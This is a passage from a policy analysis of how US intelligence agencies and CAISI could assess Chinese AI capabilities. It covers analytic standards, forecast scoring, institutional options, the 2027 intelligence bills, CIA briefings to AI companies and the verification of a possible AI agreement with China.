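Analysts are supposed to keep confidence separate from likelihood, and may not state both in the same sentence. They might write that a Chinese laboratory "likely" has a model that can complete a certain cyberattack, and then that they have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one intercepted message. The likelihood scale is fairly coarse. Two analysts who put the chance at 56% and 79% would both write "likely", although the odds are about 1.3 to 1 and 3.8 to 1 respectively.

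Confidence levels have worked less well. The 2002 estimate on Iraq used them without explaining them. According to an internal paper by the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, Directive 203 did not define them either, agencies applied different criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The directive's current text still does not explain the difference between high, moderate and low confidence. In an assessment of a foreign model, the reason for the confidence level, for example that nobody knows how many attempts the model needed, would be more useful to readers than the level itself.

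The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would put the directive into law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved the bill 14 to 3 in May. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the House committee has approved its own bill. The U.S. Congress (2025) had already ordered an annual survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity.

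A law would be harder to weaken than a directive, which the Director of National Intelligence can rewrite. Under section 603 of the bill before the U.S. Congress, agencies could add to the standards but not contradict them. Most assessments would have to include an explanation of their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, but those under 300 words or written for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. The president could therefore read a short warning about a Chinese model without the explanation that other officials would get. Section 603 also leaves the probability scale in the directive, where the director could still change it, and does not protect the ombudsman's post.

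These rules govern how analysts reach and present a judgement. They would probably have exposed some weaknesses in the Iraq estimate, such as its dependence on Curveball. They would have helped less with the missile gap, because analysts could have described their evidence honestly and still made the wrong assumption.

### Recorded forecasts, rival teams and outside reviewers

Directive 203 calls for accurate judgements but does not require agencies to record forecasts and score them later. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and an analyst's average over a few dozen forecasts shows whether they are doing better than that.

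Forecasts about AI are unusually easy to score. The CIA's *Analysis of the Soviet Union 1947–1991* includes reviews of past strategic forecasts from 1976 and 1989, thirteen years apart. An analyst who predicted the hacking score of Moonshot's next model could check the prediction within months. The Senate bill would ban intelligence staff from prediction markets that relate to secret information they have had access to, but an agency can score forecasts without betting. The main weakness is that a secret military model might never be released, so analysts would build their record on commercial models and might be much worse at judging military ones.

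Rival teams are also worth having, provided their organisers avoid the mistakes of 1976. The Senate committee wanted panels with a wide range of views. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a one-sided panel could still force a complacent bureaucracy to defend itself, and that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap. He had a point, but a panel that argues only for the more alarming answer should face an equally strong opponent. The committee found that the agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate Team B's prestigious members. For a suspected Chinese model, two teams could receive the same evidence, one arguing that the model exists and the other looking for an innocent explanation.

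Cleared outside reviewers have a mixed record. A panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft met in August 1959 to review the evidence on Soviet missiles. It had expected 20 to 30 more tests since its last meeting, but there had been only 15. It correctly concluded that this was not a crash programme, but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. A later panel judged better in September 1961, mainly because it had satellite photographs to study. It concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads.

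Several of those reviewers worked for military contractors or ran American missile programmes. The obvious candidates to review AI assessments work at companies that compete with Chinese laboratories or seek government contracts, so a panel would also need people without a financial interest. The Senate bill might make some of those people harder to find, because it would stop ODNI from using its main management account to pay for analytic work by think tanks and charities that take money from foreign governments outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

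Unclassified summaries let outsiders check at least the reasoning, but a bad summary can mislead people more than no summary would. When the CIA published an unclassified version of the Iraq estimate in October 2002, it dropped many of the caveats and did not say which agencies disagreed. A Senate inquiry found in 2004 that this had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. Without official summaries, people may get leaks instead, as they did with Team B, whose findings were garbled in the press. Hart wanted the CIA's director to review regularly what could safely be released. For an assessment of a Chinese laboratory, that would often include the likelihood, the main assumptions and any disagreement between agencies, even if the source had to stay secret.

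## Which body would do the work and who would see the results

Any agency could score its forecasts and invite outside reviewers. Other things depend on where the model evaluators work, especially whether they can read intercepted messages and whether AI companies will trust them with an unreleased model. There are at least four possible arrangements:

- A unit inside an intelligence agency. The NSA already has AISC, and the CIA could host a similar team.
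- A cleared section at CAISI.
- A joint centre that brings together CAISI, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories.
- A civilian CAISI that lends some of its staff to intelligence analysts.

| | Unit at the NSA or CIA | Cleared section at CAISI | Joint centre | CAISI staff on loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to intelligence | Best | Whatever the agencies agree to send | Good, if the agencies post analysts there | Good for the people on loan |
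| Access to domestic models | Partial | Best | Good, through CAISI | Best, since CAISI keeps its agreements |
| Technical staff | Probably few model testers | About 30 people for all of CAISI's work | Largest pool | A handful |
| Secure computing | Some, and possibly much more soon | Probably very little | Best | The host agency's |
| Independence | Low | Separate from the spies, but close to the White House | Mixed | Moderate |
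| Ability to publish | Poor | Good, after a security review | Slow, because every member has a say | Good for CAISI's own tests |

### Access to intelligence and to models

Intelligence agencies are reluctant to send their most sensitive reports to another department, since every extra reader could leak them. A unit at the CIA would face less of that reluctance, although it would still have to ask the NSA for raw intercepts.

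The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would help in two ways, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. It would permit the NSA's director to "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security, which would bring the agency closer to all-source assessment. It would also clarify that the Director of National Intelligence can share intelligence with other federal agencies. That could remove a legal doubt about CAISI, but sharing would still be optional.

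Another clause in the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), could hold CAISI back. It orders a review of how AI agents get access to the intelligence agencies' information. The bill allows a year for the review, and until it is complete, no outside department could use that information in an AI agent. A cleared section at CAISI would probably want agents to search thousands of intercepted messages, but its staff would have to read them by hand in the meantime.

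CAISI has the advantage with domestic models because companies already give it their models under its agreements, but the intelligence agencies are building their own connections. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. Companies might still hesitate to give a spy agency an unreleased model with its safeguards off, particularly if they have many customers abroad.

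The Energy Department's laboratories offer the best precedent for bringing technical experts and intelligence together. In 1965, soon after China's first nuclear test, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory set up Z Division to analyse foreign nuclear programmes for the intelligence agencies. People who understood American bombs could judge what evidence implied about Chinese ones. A joint AI centre would apply the same idea to models, but most people who build frontier models work for private companies rather than the laboratories.

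Livermore also has the computing power. Its El Capitan supercomputer, built for classified nuclear weapons work, has more than 44,000 accelerator chips, compared with the 28 that Central Command acquired. The weapons programme needs most of that capacity, but even 1% of the machine would be about 440 chips, many times the number needed to run a stolen model.

The House Intelligence Committee's bill would ban intelligence funding for the national laboratories unless they deny entry to foreigners from countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran. Few of those people could get a clearance, but some work on unclassified research. A laboratory might have to choose between keeping those researchers and getting the money for a joint centre.

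None of the four arrangements guarantees independence. An intelligence agency that has spent years getting a source into a Chinese laboratory has a reason to think the source is important. CAISI doesn't have that problem, but the White House has considerable influence over it, as the summer's publication halt showed. A joint centre would include more points of view, but its specialists could still be overruled, as the Energy Department's were when other agencies disagreed with them about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

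Lending staff is probably the best way to start, because it is cheap and the government could stop if it didn't work. An evaluator could spend two days a week with the analysts who follow Chinese laboratories and the other three testing new models at CAISI. The evaluator would stay current, the intelligence would stay in secure rooms, and CAISI could keep publishing.

Under this arrangement, someone who reads secret reports about Moonshot and also helps write a public assessment of its latest model could accidentally reveal something from the reports, so CAISI might have to give those jobs to different people. The same person would also know American companies' secrets, which the testing agreements might not allow to be used in an intelligence assessment.

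Lending a few people would not be enough if agencies began to obtain unreleased foreign models regularly. Testing them would take a permanent team and a lot of secure computing, so a joint centre at an Energy laboratory would make more sense.

### Staff, money and leadership

Federal pay is an obstacle to most of these arrangements. The government's main pay scale stops at about $197,000 a year in 2026, and an experienced researcher at a frontier AI company can earn several times as much. Agencies can pay more for up to 800 critical posts across the government, but the usual ceiling for those is about $253,000, a cabinet secretary's salary. The Energy Department's laboratories have more freedom over pay, because contractors run nearly all of them and their staff are not civil servants.

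Some good people will accept lower pay for interesting work, at least for a few years, but clearances make short stays less useful. The background check for access to top-secret material often takes more than six months, so an evaluator who stays for two years might spend a quarter of that time waiting. The government could shorten the delay by hiring people who already have clearances, but few of them are likely to be skilled at testing frontier models.

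CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left within a week in 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months and gave no reason, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News, so Raman is presumably still running it along with the rest of NIST.

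This turnover would matter for a cleared section because intelligence agencies share more readily with people they know, and a new director has to build that trust from scratch. An analyst who hired evaluators in April, expecting CAISI to read secret reports, might have found by August that nobody in charge remembered the plan.

Congress could make CAISI more stable. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary could then no longer abolish it by memo. But the law would not stop directors from leaving, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

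If CAISI received the $60 million a year that Remler proposes and spent half of it on staff, at $400,000 each including offices, benefits and equipment, it could employ 75 people. With the other half, it could rent about 1,100 chips all year at $3 an hour each. This would be a respectable testing institute, but the chips would be in commercial data centres, where CAISI could not put a stolen model or a secret report.

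Secure computing is much more expensive. The intelligence agencies have reportedly requested $9 billion for chips, which is 150 times Remler's figure for CAISI and equal to about 11% of the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for the National Intelligence Program in 2027. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of servers and cabling, $9 billion would buy 180,000 chips.

Most of those chips would presumably run American models for translation, hacking and analysis, but a small share would be plenty for evaluating foreign ones. If the agencies get anything like this sum, the shortage of secure computing will no longer be a good argument against a classified capacity, and the main constraint will be the shortage of people. Lending would also become more attractive, since CAISI's evaluators could use the agencies' machines and wouldn't need their own.

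### Britain and the rest of Europe

UK AISI is a civilian institute with close links to the security agencies. The head of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said UK AISI would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. It is a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, where GCHQ and several universities study threats to and from AI systems.

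These links mainly help the institute test models and advise on security. They don't show that its staff read intelligence about Chinese laboratories. But the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 put it in the same department as the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes all-source assessments for the prime minister. A Joint Intelligence Organisation analyst who wanted to know whether a reported test score was plausible could now ask the institute's staff. This is close to the lending arrangement, which Britain could adopt without creating a new body.

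Britain is worse placed on domestic models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the models UK AISI tests come from American companies, which can withdraw their cooperation. An institute that became too closely associated with spying might find it harder to keep that cooperation.

The European Union can demand more from companies but has less intelligence of its own. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require information about general-purpose models on the European market and, if necessary, access to test them. This power covers Chinese models offered in Europe but not those that have never been offered there, and the Act excludes military and national security uses. The EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and the EU's intelligence centre relies heavily on what national agencies choose to send.

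*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a 2025 report from RAND's European arm, argues that Europe needs a plan to prepare for AGI. Learning more about what the leading laboratories can do would be a sensible first part of such a plan, and national governments would have to do much of the work. A country such as the Netherlands could start with five or six people who follow published tests, run some of their own on open-weight models, and advise the national intelligence agency.

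Such a team would probably learn little about secret Chinese projects unless its own country's spies were very good, but it could help its government judge American warnings. For example, American officials might tell a minister that China is about to overtake the United States, and that Europe should therefore stop selling a certain machine to Chinese chipmakers. The minister would benefit from an in-house expert who can ask how many attempts the model needed to get the results behind the warning.

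### What Congress would change at AISC

Both intelligence bills for 2027 would give AISC more to do. The House committee's bill would write an expanded role for AISC into law and strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats. The Senate committee's bill is more specific. Its two main provisions on AISC are a pilot programme for sharing intelligence with AI developers and a research test-bed.

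AISC would have 180 days to set up the sharing programme, which would last three years. AISC could tell developers about attempts to break into their systems, sabotage their models or copy them through distillation. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit such activity. AISC could not choose participants in a way that gave any company a competitive advantage, and it would have to write rules for removing or disguising details that could expose a source.

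The definition of who can take part is oddly narrow. It covers a "United States citizen" who develops or runs AI and provides it to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A company isn't a citizen in the ordinary sense, but the committee's report describes the programme as being for frontier AI developers, so this is probably a drafting mistake. The requirement to supply one of these agencies is more important, because it would exclude a developer that doesn't, even if Chinese hackers were stealing its models.

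The test-bed would give private and academic researchers a secure place to study AI security at a subsidised price. They could study unreleased models if the models' owners agreed. Other federal agencies could use the test-bed if they covered the cost. The bill would restrict what researchers publish only as far as necessary to protect classified or company information, which is fairly generous for a project run by the NSA. It would also require AISC to use computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is unclear how much of those resources the test-bed would get.

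These changes would make AISC better at protecting American models but do little to help it assess foreign ones, because the test-bed requires the model owner's consent and the sharing programme mainly sends intelligence from the government to companies. The programme would help more if developers sent back their own evidence of distillation, and the bill would exempt anything they shared from freedom of information requests.

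Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. One of the nine divisions of the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is an intelligence authorisation act. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. Negotiators often change or drop committee proposals at this stage, so the Senate committee's version is a guide to what its members wanted but may differ from what becomes law.

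Congress also has broader proposals to regulate frontier AI, including the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, none of which had become law by early December. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator might be able to keep a released Chinese model off the American market, but it could not inspect a laboratory in Beijing or block a military model that is never released. The bills therefore offer another way to test models that the government can already reach, and leave closed foreign programmes to the intelligence agencies.

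### The CIA's briefings to AI companies

On 8 December the Washington Post reported that the CIA had begun sharing some top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI with leading American developers to help them "maintain their lead over China", according to Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026).

TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that one current and two former officials confirmed the briefing programme to the Post, and that one of the former officials said the CIA had created a new unit to run it. Two of the officials said the briefings went to the main developers of large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Post could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the material was. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or did not respond.

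The CIA apparently already has a team that understands Chinese AI well enough to brief the people who build American models. This is weak evidence that an intelligence agency can do this work without CAISI, because nobody outside knows whether the briefings are any good. The team may also learn a lot from the American companies, whose engineers could say which Chinese claims sound plausible.

If the CIA asks the companies to help interpret its intelligence, though, their commercial interest in how close China appears to be could influence what the president reads. An evaluator from CAISI would be a useful check, especially one with no plans to work for a developer afterwards.

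The briefings also seem to conflict with a long-standing American policy. In 2014 President Obama banned intelligence collection meant to give American companies an advantage. President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance again barred agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets "to afford a competitive advantage to United States companies". The CIA declined to say how its briefings fit with the 2022 order.

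Both rules deal with the reason for collecting intelligence, mostly through electronic surveillance, and allow collection that protects national security. If the CIA learned about a Chinese training method while finding out for the president how fast China was advancing, it could argue that it collected the secret for a legitimate purpose and only later decided to share it. A report from a human source might fall outside the surveillance order.

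That argument would become much weaker if the companies' questions influenced what the CIA collected. If an American developer asked how Moonshot had reduced its training costs, and the CIA then sent someone to find out, the agency would be doing research for the developer.

According to TechSpot, the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans during the Cold War and gave them to American defence contractors to help them design better aircraft and missiles. Agencies also regularly warn companies about hackers who are after their secrets. But the defence contractors were making weapons for the American government, whereas AI companies sell most of their products to the public and compete with businesses in allied countries.

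China's foreign ministry objected the next day. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, likened the sharing to theft and said countries should cooperate on AI rather than pursue a monopoly by any means available, according to The News International's *China breaks silence on report of CIA help for US AI firms* (2026). She also said China would protect its companies' interests.

The American government has accused China of the same behaviour for many years, with a good deal of evidence, so the complaint is somewhat hypocritical, but it could still be effective. American officials have long argued that all countries spy for their own security but that respectable ones don't pass stolen secrets to their companies. If the Post's account is right, that distinction will be much harder to defend.

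### Defence, favouritism and leaks

Whether a briefing is acceptable depends largely on its contents. If the CIA learns that Chinese hackers have a company employee's password, it should obviously tell the company, which can use the warning to protect itself and gains no other advantage over its competitors. But the details of a Chinese laboratory's new training method could save an American company months of work, and most of those details would have no defensive use.

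Many useful briefings would fall between these. For example, the CIA might tell a developer that a Chinese laboratory will probably match the developer's best hacking model within three months. The developer could use this to decide how quickly to help its customers fix their software, or when to launch its next product. The Senate bill would allow only the first use, but proving which one the company had in mind would be almost impossible.

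A defensive programme can avoid most of these problems. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, published on the same day as the Post's story, that the NSA is also working with AI companies against foreign spying. If the government wants to share more than warnings about spying, it should probably offer the same information to every American developer that can keep it secure. Otherwise five large companies will have an advantage over a start-up, a university or a competitor out of favour with the White House.

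Equal treatment makes leaks more likely, however. Suppose that five companies each have ten employees in the briefings, and that each employee has a 0.5% chance of leaking something each year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 22% in a year and 53% over the Senate programme's three years. With 20 companies, it would be about 63% in the first year. These figures are invented and people's chances of leaking aren't independent, but the risk grows quickly with the number of people briefed.

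The companies could also expose a source just by acting on the information, even if they leaked nothing. If Anthropic closed 200 fraudulent accounts the day after a Chinese laboratory's managers discussed them in a private meeting, the managers would wonder whether someone in the meeting was an informant. The agency could reduce this danger by waiting, or by mixing the accounts named in the secret tip with others that Anthropic could have found by itself, but both precautions make the information less useful.

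These risks are easier to justify for an urgent warning than for a general briefing on Chinese progress. A company warned that its model is about to be stolen can prevent a serious loss. Learning that China is four months behind instead of six would probably change little about what the company does, because competition with other American developers already gives it strong reason to hurry.

### Allies, Congress and the public

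Allies would want the findings too. The other Five Eyes countries already exchange intelligence with the United States, but a country normally needs the supplier's permission before passing a secret on. If UK AISI helped to assess a Chinese laboratory using an American source, the British government would normally need American permission to show the result to France or Japan.

This could leave out countries with something to contribute. Japan's AI Safety Institute has tested GLM-5.3, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The United States wants both countries to restrict exports to China. They are more likely to keep restricting them if they can see why, and if they don't suspect that the CIA is using the same intelligence to help American companies beat theirs.

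The current official told the Post that Congress knew about the CIA's briefings. In intelligence matters, "Congress" usually means the two intelligence committees, or only their leaders. Members who write AI laws may sit on other committees and see nothing. The House Science Committee, for instance, could decide how large CAISI should be without knowing what a cleared section would have to read. A classified briefing for the senior members of those other committees would be a modest improvement.

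The Senate bill would also require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and the intelligence committees a written analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the government granted an export licence for advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights. The main part would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. If this rule applied to every licence, it could produce hundreds of long reports that nobody had time to read properly. The analyses would be more useful for a few large decisions, where a model evaluator could help explain what the buyer might build.

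The public needs much less detail. The Director of National Intelligence already publishes an annual threat assessment, which could include a range for how far China's unreleased models are behind or ahead of its public ones, with a level of confidence. Even a very wide range would be worth publishing, because politicians would find it harder to claim that secret evidence supported whatever they wanted to do.

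### An agreement with China

A classified capacity could make an agreement on AI more practical. Neither government would accept limits on its most powerful models if it could not detect the other breaking them. American satellites monitored Soviet compliance with nuclear arms treaties. In 1983, for example, they found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty on missile defences. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989.

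An AI violation would be harder to expose. Everybody knew that American satellites were watching the Soviet Union, and the radar was as big as a tall building. If the evidence of a forbidden training run came from one engineer, the United States could not prove the violation to China or other countries without endangering that engineer. A private channel would help somewhat, because each side could ask the other to explain suspicious activity without saying how it knew about it.

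The evaluators could also advise negotiators on which limits the agency could verify. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt site, estimates of the training run ranged from 0.6 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If an agreement set the limit at 3 × 10²⁶, the agency could not tell whether China had kept to it. The agency could be fairly sure that this site had complied with a limit of 10²⁷, though it might still have missed another site. Negotiators who didn't know this could easily agree to a limit that the agency couldn't verify, which could lead to years of accusations.

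The Senate bill's 90-day rule would also apply here, since it covers any AI agreement with a foreign government. The ten subjects it lists for each assessment suit a sale of chips to a friendly country better than a treaty with a rival. They include the other country's export controls and its commercial ties with China, but not whether American agencies could detect a broken promise to limit AI training. If the requirement becomes law, Congress should probably add that question.

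Secret briefings to American companies would make any such agreement harder to reach. China might accept American satellites checking its data centres for violations, but it would be much less willing to tolerate monitoring, or to let inspectors in, if it thought OpenAI would receive the results. Obama and Xi Jinping already agreed in 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies, though American officials have often accused China of breaking that agreement.

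The United States could protect future monitoring by keeping it separate from help for industry. The team that checked China's compliance would not brief companies, and the rules would forbid it to share technical methods it came across. China could not verify the separation, so it might not believe it was real. But the separation would also help protect the assessments from bias, because evaluators without corporate customers would have less reason to exaggerate how advanced a Chinese laboratory was.
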